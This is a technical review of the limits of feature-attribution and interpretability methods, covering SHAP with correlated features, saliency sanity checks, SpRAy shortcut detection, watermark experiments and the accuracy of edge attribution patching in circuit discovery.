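They differ only when $x_2$ is present alone. Marginal SHAP then replaces $x_1$ with unrelated values, which average to zero. Conditional SHAP infers $x_1$ from its copy. With two features there are two possible orders of arrival, so the score of $x_2$ is

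$$\phi_2=\tfrac12\big[v(\{2\})-v(\varnothing)\big]+\tfrac12\big[v(\{1,2\})-v(\{1\})\big]$$

The last bracket is zero in both forms. Marginal SHAP therefore gives $(x_1,\,0)$ and conditional SHAP gives $(x_1/2,\,x_1/2)$. Both calculations are exact.

If the table also has an independent column $x_3$ with the same spread, and the model is $f=x_1+0.6x_3$, the marginal scores are 1 for $x_1$, 0 for $x_2$ and 0.6 for $x_3$, on a scale where a column used alone with a weight of 1 scores 1. The conditional scores are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. A feature-selection tool that keeps one column would pick $x_1$ from the marginal scores but $x_3$ from the conditional ones, although $x_1$ accounts for 74% of the variance in the output and $x_3$ for only 26%. If the table held ten copies of $x_1$, each would get a conditional score of 0.1, and a threshold of 0.2 would discard the strongest signal in the table.

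Marginal SHAP avoids this dilution, but its scores depend on which columns the model happened to use. Another training run might produce a model that uses $x_2$ and ignores $x_1$, or one that averages them. All these models give identical predictions on every real row, but marginal SHAP ranks their columns differently. A column with a score of zero can still be informative, since a new model could use $x_2$ just as well as $x_1$.

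In a fairness audit, suppose $x_2$ records which of two groups an applicant belongs to, and $x_1$ is a postcode indicator that happens to match it exactly. Marginal SHAP gives group membership a score of zero, so an auditor who checks only that score would approve the model. Yet the model's outputs differ between the two groups as much as they would if it used group membership directly. Conditional SHAP gives group membership half the credit, which would alert the auditor to the disparity. The engineer might respond by deleting the group membership column, but this would change nothing because the model never used it.

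Marginal SHAP is suited to finding which columns the model uses, and conditional SHAP to finding which columns help predict its output. An auditor worried about unequal outcomes can compare the average prediction for each group without using either. Organisations under audit may exploit weaknesses in explanation methods, and Sridhar and colleagues cite work on models designed to hide their use of race or gender from these methods.

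Exact copies are unusual, but correlated columns produce a weaker version of the same effect. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are standard normal variables with correlation $\rho$ and the model is still $f=x_1$, conditional SHAP gives the unused column $x_2$ a score of $\rho x_2/2$. At a correlation of 0.8, the average size of that score is about 55% of the average for $x_1$. According to Wilming and colleagues, Janzing and colleagues argued in 2020 that conditional expectations are flawed for this purpose and recommended the marginal form. But switching forms doesn't solve the suppressor problem. In the earlier example, conditional SHAP still gives $x_2$ half of what $x_2$ adds once $x_1$ is known.

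### Heatmaps that barely depend on the model

Some heatmaps mostly reflect the input image rather than what the network learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested for this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output backwards, and redrawing the heatmap after each step. A heatmap that reflects what the network learned should change as the trained weights are replaced. Plain gradient maps did change, but guided backpropagation maps did not. The researchers pointed out that an edge detector, which uses no trained model, produces images similar to the guided backpropagation maps.

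*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* also reports a test on networks trained with randomly shuffled labels, which could only memorise the answers. Integrated gradients still outlined the handwritten digits. This happens because the formula includes the factor $x_i-x'_i$, which is zero for every black pixel when the baseline is black. Only the digit's pixels can then receive a score, whatever the network has learned.

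A clustering tool could find distinct groups in heatmaps that trace a picture's outlines even if the network were untrained, because pictures with similar outlines would give similar maps.

Yona and Greenfeld argued in 2021 that the tasks used in these tests had confounded the results. If the object that matters for the label is also the most prominent thing in the picture, a method that finds the object will look much like one that merely traces the picture. Using simple custom-made tasks, they showed that some of the original conclusions may have come from the choice of task.

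Binder and colleagues raised a different objection in 2023: even a good heatmap should keep some of its structure when the top of a network is randomised, because the activations below don't change and channels with large activations will probably still contribute strongly to the output. They also showed that uninformative maps can score very well, since a map of pure noise changes completely every time. Passing the randomisation test is therefore weak evidence for a method. Failing it is more worrying, though how much more depends on which layers the researcher randomised and how much of the map's structure comes from the input.

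### Preferences for words and positions

The same kind of bias occurs in text. *Explanation Bias is a Product* tested six attribution methods on BERT and ModernBERT, an older and a newer language model. In one experiment, every input was a random sequence of 20 full stops and commas with a random label, so there was nothing to learn, and the models performed at about chance. The researchers trained each model ten times and recorded which position got the highest score in each input. Without bias, each position would get the highest score about 5% of the time.

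The table shows how far the actual distribution was from an even one, on a scale from 0 (perfectly even) to 1.

| Attribution method | BERT | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Gradient times input | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Integrated gradients times input | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| SHAP | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| LIME | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Integrated gradients without that multiplication | 0.11 | 0.16 |

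On ModernBERT, the plain gradient gave the first position much higher scores than the others. Integrated gradients spread its scores more evenly across positions but scored full stops higher than commas. A tool that counted the highest-scoring words across a corpus could report that a model relies on opening words or on punctuation, depending on its base method. Standard deletion tests on ModernBERT did not flag the plain gradient as unusual.

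Across three artificial datasets and six methods, the newer model, ModernBERT, had lower position bias than BERT in 13 of 18 comparisons, but higher bias towards particular words or punctuation marks in 15 of 18.

Models that have learned nothing are an extreme case, because no real signal influences the scores. The researchers therefore trained both models to recognise texts about cause and effect, which they did almost perfectly. Each text contained three sentences, either all causal or all non-causal, and the data included all six orders, so the sentence with the strongest signal should have appeared equally often in each position. BERT's scores tended to be higher for the last sentence, especially in non-causal texts. For causal texts on ModernBERT, the bias was 0.11 with SHAP and 0.01 with LIME. These figures cover three positions rather than twenty, so they aren't directly comparable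 with the table, but they suggest that the problem can be small when the model has a clear cue.

In the artificial experiments, the method that differed most from the others also had the most uneven distribution of positions in all six combinations of model and dataset, and the most uneven distribution of words in four of the six. An analyst with several sets of scores therefore has some reason to distrust the outlier, at least for biases of this kind.

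Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. The two forms of SHAP, for example, rank a duplicated column differently because they are based on different choices. Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements to such choices, including what counts as an absent feature, which baseline to use and what path to follow from the baseline to the input. They argue that the question of which method is correct is usually ill-posed and amounts to asking which axioms one prefers.

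People who use methods that score input features normally want to know something specific, such as whether a higher income would improve a loan applicant's chances. That question has a right answer for any given model. If two methods lead the applicant to opposite answers, at least one of them is a poor guide, even if both rest on reasonable axioms.

### A limit on what scores can reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that a large class of attribution methods can't reliably answer such questions. The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, two properties usually considered strengths. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions that each depend on one feature, each feature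 gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

In a model with a single feature, completeness forces the feature's score to be $f(x)-f(x')$, where $x'$ is the baseline. Let $x=1$ and $x'=0$. Model A is $f(x)=x$. Model B rises in a straight line from 0 at $x=0$ to 1.2 at $x=0.8$, then falls with a slope of −1, passing through 1 at $x=1$. The feature gets a score of 1 in both models, but if $x$ is income and the output is a loan approval score, a slightly higher income helps the applicant under model A and hurts them under model B.

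The theorem extends this to models with many features, under two assumptions. The first is that the user wants to know the model's behaviour within some interval around the input, and the baseline includes values outside that interval. An all-black baseline image usually meets this condition, as does a set of training data with a single example outside the interval. The second is that the possible models are varied enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside the interval with simple, piecewise linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition because they are piecewise linear functions.

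Under these assumptions, no rule based only on the scores is guaranteed to beat random guessing at telling whether the model rises or falls inside the interval. The same holds for any other pair of behaviours there. The rule's worst-case rates of correctly identifying each behaviour, across all possible models, add up to at most 100%, a total that a coin toss already reaches with 50% for each. The proof constructs two models that receive the same score but differ in exactly the behaviour in question.

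SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy completeness and linearity, but the theorem shows that their scores can still fail to answer the user's question. Sarpong and Commey instead present the theorem as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, and that disagreement is therefore unavoidable.

This result is a worst case, and training might never produce such models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also analyzed an average case. For models of the form $f(x)=ax^n-x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution and a suitable baseline, the score and the slope at $x=1$ have opposite signs in 25% to 50% of models.

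They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and sampled 20 test examples from each dataset. They then varied one feature at a time within 10% of its range to see whether the output rose, fell or responded strongly. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing at predicting these responses in almost all the experiments. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets, although not reliably. On images, every method was close to guessing.

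The image results are less damning than they sound, because the researchers treated each pixel as a separate feature, whereas people who read heatmaps look at whole regions. SHAP is also meant to compare an input with a baseline, not to describe the effect of small changes to that input. However, people do use its scores in this way. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the estimated benefit of the treatment.

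The theorem does not rule out every use of these methods. If the model is linear, SHAP, integrated gradients and the gradient all describe its behaviour correctly. The gradient is also reliable for sufficiently small changes to the input, and it distinguishes models A and B, whose slopes are 1 and −1.

For larger changes, the user can run the model repeatedly on altered inputs. Suppose the output never changes more than $L$ times as fast as one feature, and the user wants to know whether it moves by at least $\varepsilon$ somewhere within a range of width $\delta$. A test with $n$ random queries never raises a false alarm, and it finds a real effect with a probability of at least

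$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}$$

With $L=1$, $\delta=0.5$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, ten queries detect the effect at least 89% of the time, and twenty detect it almost 99% of the time. But the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 queries would detect a 1% change in output more than 90% of the time. Lapuschkin and colleagues didn't need so many queries in the horse experiment because they already had a specific edit to test.

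Scoring features in groups may help in other cases. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) separately proves that a single group of correlated features is enough to prevent ordinary feature scores from representing even extremely simple functions, and it gives a positive result for methods that score groups. In the duplicated-feature example, the pair $x_1$ and $x_2$ gets a total of $x_1$ under both forms of SHAP, so the two forms agree. In the suppressor example, marginal SHAP gives the pair a total of $y$, which is exactly the signal. Someone still has to decide which features belong together, and the group's score can't show which of its members is linked to the target.

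## Tools that look for shortcuts by grouping heatmaps

A single heatmap with a bright watermark could be a fluke, so people who search for shortcuts look for patterns across many heatmaps. SpRAy, the program that Lapuschkin and colleagues ran on the horse pictures, sorts the heatmaps of one class into groups. Some of its steps reduce errors in the heatmaps, and others preserve or enlarge them.

### How SpRAy forms its groups

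SpRAy starts with an LRP heatmap for every picture in the class. The classifier that relied on the watermark was a Fisher vector model, an older kind of image classifier that summarises small patches of a picture and applies a linear formula to the summary. LRP could trace its answers only to the patches, so the researchers spread each patch's score evenly over its pixels.

SpRAy then shrinks every heatmap to a grid of 20 × 20 cells by adding up the scores in each cell. Random errors in single pixels largely cancel, but so do correct positive and negative scores in the same cell. An error that covers a whole watermark remains. Results were similar with grids from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50. The watermark's position matters more than the grid size because SpRAy compares heatmaps cell by cell, which makes a watermark that always sits in one corner much easier to find than one that moves around.

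Next, SpRAy links each heatmap to its $k$ most similar neighbours. The researchers set $k=\log n$ for a class of $n$ pictures, or about 6 for 400 pictures. Every heatmap gets at least this many links, even if it resembles nothing else, and a link between near-identical heatmaps counts the same as a link between vaguely similar ones. The program writes the links as a matrix $W$, with a 1 for each linked pair and a 0 for every other pair, and computes

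$$L=D-W$$

where $D$ lists each heatmap's number of links on its diagonal. The number of zero eigenvalues of $L$ equals the number of completely separate groups. Take four heatmaps, with A linked to B and C linked to D. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, so there are two groups. If an error in one heatmap adds a link between B and C, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.59, 2 and 3.41, and formally only one group remains.

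Real groups nearly always have a few stray links between them, so the analyst looks for several eigenvalues close to zero followed by a jump, called the eigengap, and takes the number of eigenvalues before the jump as the number of groups. A standard clustering algorithm then assigns each heatmap to a group. SpRAy uses a normalised version of $L$ so that classes of different sizes are comparable.

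Finally, a person looks at examples from each group and decides, using only the images and their heatmaps, whether the group represents a shortcut.

### What the groups found

When Lapuschkin and colleagues clustered the Fisher vector heatmaps for horses, there were clear jumps after the third and fourth eigenvalues. When they clustered the horse pictures themselves, or the heatmaps of a neural network trained on the same task, the largest jump came after the first eigenvalue, which means a single group. So the watermark groups did not come from the pictures alone. They could still partly reflect the explanation method, because the researchers used different LRP rules for the two models.

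SpRAy also exposed a shortcut in the neural network that the researchers had missed when they inspected its heatmaps by hand. To make pictures square, they had padded them with copies of the border pixels. One group of aeroplane heatmaps had high scores along the top and bottom edges, where the padding was usually plain blue sky. When the researchers tried other kinds of padding, random noise lowered the network's score for "aeroplane" the most, and sky-blue padding lowered it much less. Sky-blue padding also raised the score in pictures without aeroplanes.

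The researchers did not test every claim this way. The neural network recognised horses especially well in pictures with hurdles, and they concluded from the heatmaps that it relied on the horse in mid-jump and the rider's knees rather than on the hurdles. This may be right, but the conclusion is only as reliable as LRP, the method that produced the heatmaps.

### Ranking the groups and removing the cue

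Reading eigenvalues by hand is impractical for ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* therefore gives each class a separability score:

$$\tau=\frac{1}{|\mathbb{K}|}\sum_{C\in\mathbb{K}}R(C)$$

$\mathbb{K}$ is a set of ways to divide the heatmaps into groups. For each division $C$, $R(C)$ compares the distance between the groups with the spread within them. A consistent error in the heatmaps can raise $\tau$ just as a real shortcut can, because both produce tight, distinct groups.

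The researchers tested the score on handwritten digits. For each digit in turn, they coloured 20% of its training images, using a different colour for each digit, and trained a new network. They then coloured all the validation images. A network that had learned the shortcut would tend to classify them all as the digit that was coloured in training.

Six of the ten networks had high separability scores. Five of these (for the digits 0, 3, 6, 7 and 9) had learned the shortcut, and their accuracy on the coloured images fell below 30%. The network for the digit 1 also had a high score but was much less affected by the colour. The network for the digit 8 often misclassified coloured images as eights, yet its score was close to zero.

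On ImageNet, the researchers checked 103 classes by eye for suspicious cues. Among the 20 classes with the highest $\tau$, a higher score was a good indicator of such a cue. Among the 20 lowest and 63 chosen at random, it was about as good as chance. Inspecting the pictures could not confirm that the classifier used these cues. Even in a suspicious class, the most distinct group may be harmless. For "swimming trunks", the two most distinct groups contained ordinary pictures of the trunks, and the third contained bare male torsos, which the researchers considered a shortcut.

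Once someone has identified a cue, *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* offers two ways to make the model ignore it. One adds the cue to examples from other classes and continues training, so that the cue no longer predicts the label. The other leaves most of the model unchanged and edits its internal activations $a$:

$$h(a)=(I-vv^{\top})a+vv^{\top}z$$

Here $v$ is a unit vector that separates activations for pictures with the cue from those without it, and $z$ is the average activation for pictures without it. The edit gives every picture the same value along $v$ and leaves all directions orthogonal to $v$ unchanged.

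SpRAy's groups can supply the labels for finding $v$, so grouping errors can damage the model. Suppose the first of two activations represents the watermark and the second the outline of a horse. The correct direction is (1, 0), but mislabelled pictures change the estimate to (0.8, 0.6). If $z$ is zero, the edit turns an outline signal of (0, 1) into (−0.48, 0.64). This removes about a third of the outline signal and adds a false watermark signal.

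### Cats, dogs and watermarks

Clark and colleagues tested whether heatmaps highlight a watermark because the model has learned to use it. They took 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs and prepared three versions. In the first, the watermark, a pale, translucent logo, covered part of 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures, so it helped predict the label. In the second, it appeared on half of the pictures of each animal, so it didn't help. In the third, none of the pictures had the watermark.

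The researchers trained 25 small convolutional networks on each version. They made two copies of every test picture, one with the watermark and one without, and computed heatmaps with five attribution methods, including deconvolution (an older relative of the gradient method) and two versions of LRP that treat positive and negative contributions differently. For each heatmap, they divided the average score of the watermark's pixels by the average score of all pixels. A ratio of 1 means the watermark gets no special emphasis.

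| Attribution method | Watermark informative in training | Watermark uninformative in training | Watermark absent in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| LRP-ε | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 |

The watermark scored roughly twice the average in all three cases, and the highest ratios came from networks trained without it. On the copies without the watermark, the same pixels scored 1.0 to 1.2 times the average. A simple edge filter, which uses no trained model, gave the watermark 1.7 times the average score.

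The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 42% to 72% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method and the networks compared. Whether the watermark had been informative or uninformative in training explained at most 3%. Clark and colleagues concluded that the heatmaps mostly reflected how visually prominent the watermark was rather than what the networks had learned.

The 3% figure makes the methods look slightly worse than they are, because it pools pictures with and without the watermark, and those without it have ratios near 1 however the network was trained. For pictures with the watermark, the study's means and standard errors imply that the informative and uninformative cases differ by about one standard deviation for LRP-αβ, so training would explain about 20% of the variation. But these ratios are averages over five networks, which smooths out differences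 that an analyst with one network would face. The analyst would also need to know what ratio to expect from a network that ignores the watermark.

The researchers then reversed the colour encoding, so that 1 stood for the darkest value and 0 for the brightest. The pictures looked the same, and networks trained on them were about as accurate as before. Yet Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermarked area a lower ratio when the logo was present than when it was absent, even in networks for which the logo was informative. Integrated gradients did the same, except in networks trained without the logo. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still tended to highlight the logo.

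This reversal happens because LRP-ε multiplies each pixel's value by a weight, so a pixel with a value near zero gets little credit. For integrated gradients, the baseline of zeros changes from a black picture to a white one, and a pale logo differs little from white. Each heatmap may be correct for the zero point it uses, but an analyst who wants to know whether the logo matters could get opposite answers depending on how the software stores colours.

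A second experiment varied the brightness of whole pictures. Using 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, the researchers darkened half of the animals and lightened half of the vehicles, changed both classes equally, or changed neither. Brighter test pictures generally led to higher lightness scores, regardless of how the network had been trained. The exception was deconvolution, whose lightness scores responded to darkening and lightening only in networks for which brightness had been informative, as a shortcut detector's should.

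### A watermark can affect a model that never learned it

A heatmap may be accurate about the model even when an uninformative watermark gets a high score. The table below shows how well each kind of network separated cats from dogs. Each figure is the percent chance that the network scores a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture, so guessing gives 50.

| Training pictures | Test: watermark mostly on dogs | Test: watermark on half of each | Test: no watermark |
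|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark mostly on dogs | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Watermark on half of each | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| No watermark | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

Networks trained without watermarks did worse when the test pictures had them. The watermark therefore changed their outputs, and a heatmap that highlights it can be faithful to the model. These networks also did worse when the watermark was mostly on dogs than when it was spread evenly, which suggests that it tended to push them towards "cat", although results varied considerably between networks. They could not have learned this from the labels, so the watermark may just have disrupted their predictions because it was an unfamiliar bright shape.

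Novelty can't explain the heatmaps from networks trained on images with the logo equally often on cats and dogs, since those networks performed about as well with the logo as without it. They may have used the logo as a suppressor, in which case those heatmaps could be faithful too.

Clark and colleagues had matching copies of every test picture, but they compared accuracy and heatmap scores rather than the change in each network's output. Their results therefore don't show how much of the emphasis on the logo was unfaithful. Whatever the amount, the highlighted logo misleads someone looking for shortcuts.

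### How far the results apply to SpRAy

Clark and colleagues tested one small network architecture, with default settings for each attribution method. They also took the absolute value of every score, which discards the sign that SpRAy keeps. If a network has learned that the logo means "dog", the logo should consistently count towards "dog". If the logo is uninformative, it might count towards "dog" in one picture and "cat" in another. The absolute values could be the same in both cases, but the signed heatmaps would differ.

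Their LRP settings also differ from those in the SpRAy papers. The original watermark heatmaps came from a Fisher vector model and spread scores evenly over patches. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* uses different LRP rules near the output, in the middle of the network and near the input. For networks that played Atari games, Lapuschkin and colleagues had already used a special rule for the first layer because black pixels would otherwise get no score. The results from reversing the colours may therefore not apply to these versions of LRP.

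Pahde and colleagues proposed in 2023 to go further and tune the settings until heatmaps highlight the right objects in annotated pictures. Clark and colleagues reply that such annotations are rarely available, and that tuning on them favours what people already expect to see. A method tuned to highlight known signs of disease might miss an unexpected cue that the model uses. This objection to tuning on human annotations is serious, but it applies less to tuning on models with planted shortcuts, because an experiment can confirm what each model uses. The best settings for those models might still not transfer to others.

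### Whether grouping adds information

Grouping could reveal a difference that average scores hide. Two sets of heatmaps might put the same average emphasis on the watermark, but only one set might split into clear groups. The experiment with coloured digits offers some support for this. The researchers coloured the same share of images for every digit, but only some networks produced distinct groups, and most of those had learned the shortcut. The evidence is limited because there were only ten networks and each digit had its own colour, so differences between the colours could also have affected the grouping.

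Clark and colleagues used singular value decomposition, a technique related to SpRAy, to find the main pattern of variation across heatmaps of watermarked pictures. The logo was clearly visible in that pattern for every attribution method, whether it was informative, uninformative or new to the network. They did not run SpRAy, but these results suggest that it might form groups around the logo in all three cases.

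*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* tested SpRAy while comparing methods for correcting models that rely on shortcuts. The researchers deliberately used little data and very strong links between the shortcut and the label. All but one of the correction methods need to know which pictures contain the shortcut, so they ran these once with the true shortcut labels and once with SpRAy's. They report that SpRAy struggles with complex features and with severe imbalance between groups.

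The way SpRAy links heatmaps helps explain the problem with imbalance. Suppose it links each heatmap to six others ($k = 6$), and only four dog pictures lack a watermark. Each of those four heatmaps can link to only three others in its group, so at least three of its links must go outside the group. A group this small can never separate completely, however accurate the heatmaps are.

These models relied on the shortcuts, so the comparison tests whether SpRAy can find a cue that a model uses, but not how often it also reports a cue that the model ignores, which is the error the cat and dog experiments make more likely.

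### What a flag is worth

Bayes' rule shows why that error rate matters. Let $p$ be the probability, before the analysis, that a model uses a particular watermark as a shortcut. Let $a$ be the chance that the tool flags a watermark the model uses, and $b$ the chance that it flags one the model doesn't use. After a flag, the probability becomes

$$P(\text{used}\mid\text{flag})=\frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)b}$$

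If $a=b$, this simplifies to $p$, and the flag adds nothing. The table uses illustrative numbers, with a starting probability of 20%.

| Chance of a flag if used | Chance of a flag if unused | Probability of use after a flag |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 20% |
| 90% | 60% | 27% |
| 90% | 30% | 43% |
| 90% | 5% | 82% |

The tool in the top row finds 90% of real shortcuts, but a flag from it doesn't change the probability that the model uses a watermark. If the tool flagged unused watermarks more often than used ones, a flag would lower that probability. This could happen with pictures from a new source, since networks trained on images without the watermark gave it the highest scores.

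The analyst can still learn from a flag that the pictures contain a watermark, which is useful in itself. Lapuschkin and colleagues point out that the tag on the horse pictures in a widely used collection had gone unnoticed for years.

### The edit that would settle the question

The direct test is to paste the watermark onto pictures that lack it and record how the model's output changes. This also avoids having to reconstruct whatever lies underneath an existing watermark. The output could change simply because the model finds the mark unfamiliar, so the test needs a control: a different logo of the same size, brightness and position, which did not appear in training. Let $f$ be the model's score for "dog", $x_w$ a picture with the watermark and $x_c$ the same picture with the control logo. The effect of interest is the average over many pictures of both cats and dogs:

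$$E=\overline{f(x_w)-f(x_c)}$$

If $E$ is clearly positive, the model uses this particular watermark as evidence for "dog". If both logos change the model's output equally, $E$ will be close to zero, even if every heatmap highlights them. The control logo has to match the watermark closely, because a difference in brightness or sharpness could also affect $E$.

The analyst can measure how much the shortcut matters in use by breaking the link between the watermark and the label in the test pictures. In the cat and dog experiments, this lowered the score of the networks trained with an informative watermark from 92.3 to 79.0, while the networks trained with an uninformative one stayed at about 89. Neither test needs a heatmap, but for both, someone must first identify the watermark as a possible shortcut.

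## Tools that find circuits from estimated causal effects

Pasting a watermark into a picture tests one suspected cue. Circuit-discovery tools run a similar experiment on thousands of connections inside a language model, and no one has to suspect a particular connection first. These tools aren't immune to the problems of heatmaps, even though their base method measures causal effects. Exact measurement is too slow for most models, so most tools approximate it, and even the exact effects vary a lot from prompt to prompt.

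### From one patched connection to a circuit

Most language models are transformers. They consist of attention heads, which move information between words, and MLP layers, which process each word's position separately. Each component's input is the sum of the outputs of the components before it, so each component connects to every later one. GPT-2 small, an early and much-studied model, has 32,491 connections.

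A common test case is the indirect-object task. Given "After Anna and Tom left the office, Tom handed the keys to", the model should answer "Anna", and $m$ is its score for "Anna" minus its score for "Tom". The contrasting prompt $x^*$ uses three different names, so no name repeats. Researchers can also apply activation patching to a single connection by replacing the signal $e(x)$ it carries on the original prompt with the signal $e(x^*)$ it carries on the contrasting prompt. The exact effect $\Delta_e$ is the resulting change in $m$.

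Measuring this for every connection takes about two runs per connection and prompt pair, or 65 million runs for 1,000 pairs in GPT-2 small. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, avoided these runs by applying attribution patching to connections, a method called edge attribution patching (EAP):

$$\hat\Delta_e=\big(e(x^*)-e(x)\big)^{\top}\frac{\partial m}{\partial e}\bigg|_{e=e(x)}$$

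For each prompt pair, two forward passes and one backward pass give the scores for all connections at once, so 1,000 pairs need about 3,000 passes. The researchers averaged the scores over prompt pairs and kept the $k$ connections with scores largest in magnitude as the circuit.

EAP's results were compared with circuits that researchers had already worked out by hand for three tasks. On two of them, EAP recovered the known circuit better than ACDC, a slower program that removes connections one at a time and tests each removal by activation patching. This was surprising because EAP's scores were inaccurate. On a task that involved completing documentation for Python functions, the scores explained only 27% of the variation in the exact effects.

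Syed and colleagues also fitted a line to these scores, and took its slope of 0.531 to mean that EAP makes effects look about twice as large as they are. But when points scatter widely, the slope depends on which variable the line predicts. If the line predicted the estimates from the exact effects instead, its slope would be 0.27/0.531, or about 0.51, which would suggest that EAP makes effects look about half as large as they are. So the fit shows that the estimates are imprecise, but not that they are generally too high. There is better evidence that EAP overestimates the effects of a few outlying connections. When they moved the signal gradually towards its replacement, the effect levelled off, while the straight-line estimate kept growing.

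Imprecise scores can still produce a good circuit if the important connections score far higher than the rest. The researchers acknowledge that hand-built circuits are an imperfect standard, so a tool could match one closely and repeat its omissions.

### Where the linear estimate fails

EAP assumes that the output keeps changing at the rate it has at the original prompt. This assumption fails badly when a component is saturated, meaning that a small change in its input has almost no effect but a large one does. Attention heads are often saturated. If only one word's attention score $s$ varies, the word's share of attention follows the S-shaped curve $1/(1+e^{-s})$. Suppose $s$ is 6 on the original prompt and −6 on the contrasting one, and let $m$ be the word's share of attention.

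| Method | Estimated change in attention |
|---|---|
| Exact patching | −0.995 |
| EAP | −0.030 |
| EAP with a second-order correction | −0.206 |
| Integrated gradients with five steps | −0.984 |

The head switches from almost full attention to almost none, but EAP's estimate is about 3% of the actual change, so a circuit tool would probably drop the connection. *AtP* (2024) reports many such false negatives, especially among queries and keys, the vectors from which a head computes its attention scores. Its method recomputes the attention exactly after the patch and uses a linear estimate only for the rest of the model, which greatly reduced the number of false negatives.

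The second-order correction in the table adds a term for the curvature of $m$ at the starting point. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a correction of this kind and argues that the curvature term accounts for most of EAP's error. That is plausible for modest changes, but the change in the example is so large that the rest of the error is larger than the curvature term.

The integrated-gradients variant, EAP-IG, averages the gradient at $K$ points between the two signals:

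$$\hat\Delta_e^{\mathrm{IG}}=\big(e(x^*)-e(x)\big)^{\top}\,\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\partial m}{\partial e}\bigg|_{e=e(x^*)+\frac kK\left(e(x)-e(x^*)\right)}$$

EAP-IG calculates a gradient at each of several points, some of which lie on the steep part of the curve, so its estimate is close to the true value. It is still an approximation, because a widely used version moves the input vectors of the whole prompt from $x^*$ to $x$, which changes every signal in the model at once, whereas patching changes only one.

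EAP also fails completely when $m$ measures the divergence between the patched and original outputs. This divergence is zero before patching and can't be negative, so the starting point is a minimum, where the gradient is zero, and every connection gets a score of zero. EAP-IG avoids this because it computes most of its gradients at other points.

If a head is saturated on most prompts, its score is too low on those prompts. This error is a bias, so averaging over more prompts would not remove it.

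### How much scores and circuits vary

To separate real variation from approximation error, Méloux and colleagues computed the exact effect of every connection in GPT-2 small on two tasks, the indirect-object task and the task of completing a span of years with a later year. The standard deviation of a connection's exact effect across prompts was often close to half its mean. With EAP's estimates, it often exceeded the mean. With that much variation, a researcher using EAP would need at least four times as many prompts to estimate the average effect with the same relative precision as exact effects give.

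They attribute the increase to noise from the approximation. However, both the mean and the standard deviation were generally smaller under EAP than under exact patching. The ratio of standard deviation to mean could only have risen if the mean shrank by a larger proportion, so part of the problem is lost signal. More prompts would reduce the noise but not recover that signal.

The researchers then looked at whole circuits from EAP-IG, using GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and the instruction-tuned version of Llama. They added a third task, choosing a verb form that agrees with its subject. Their measure of overlap was the Jaccard index, the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them:

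$$J(E_1,E_2)=\frac{|E_1\cap E_2|}{|E_1\cup E_2|}$$

Two circuits of 20 connections that share 15 have an index of 15/25, or 0.6. To simulate sampling error, the researchers resampled the original prompts with replacement to make 100 datasets and ran the search on each. The average index was 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with that index each contain about 72% of the other's connections. The average was 0.790 for newly generated datasets and 0.799 for paraphrased prompts.

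The results behind these averages differ widely. Below, circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the model's.

| Model and task | Overlap, resampled prompts | Overlap, new datasets | Circuit error, resampled prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.11 |
| GPT-2 small, verb agreement | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, indirect object | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.66 |
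| Llama-3.2-1B, later year | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, verb agreement | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The perfect score for GPT-2 small on verb agreement means little, because its circuit consisted of a single connection under nearly all settings. Several of the Llama circuits failed to reproduce the model's answers on most prompts, so their instability may reflect failed searches more than the model's mechanisms. GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task is a fairer test because its circuits mostly reproduced the model's answers, but their scores were still below the 0.8 that the researchers tentatively suggest as a minimum.

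New datasets gave steadier circuits than resampled ones, which is odd because a fresh sample of the same size should contain about as much sampling noise. The researchers suggest that individual connections vary while the general mechanism persists across prompts. But the circuit error for Llama on the indirect-object task also fell from 0.66 with resampled prompts to 0.15 with new datasets, so the two sets of prompts may have differed in other ways. The average for paraphrases also leaves out verb agreement. On the five model-task combinations shared by all three tests, the averages are 0.43 for resampled prompts, 0.75 for new datasets and 0.80 for paraphrases.

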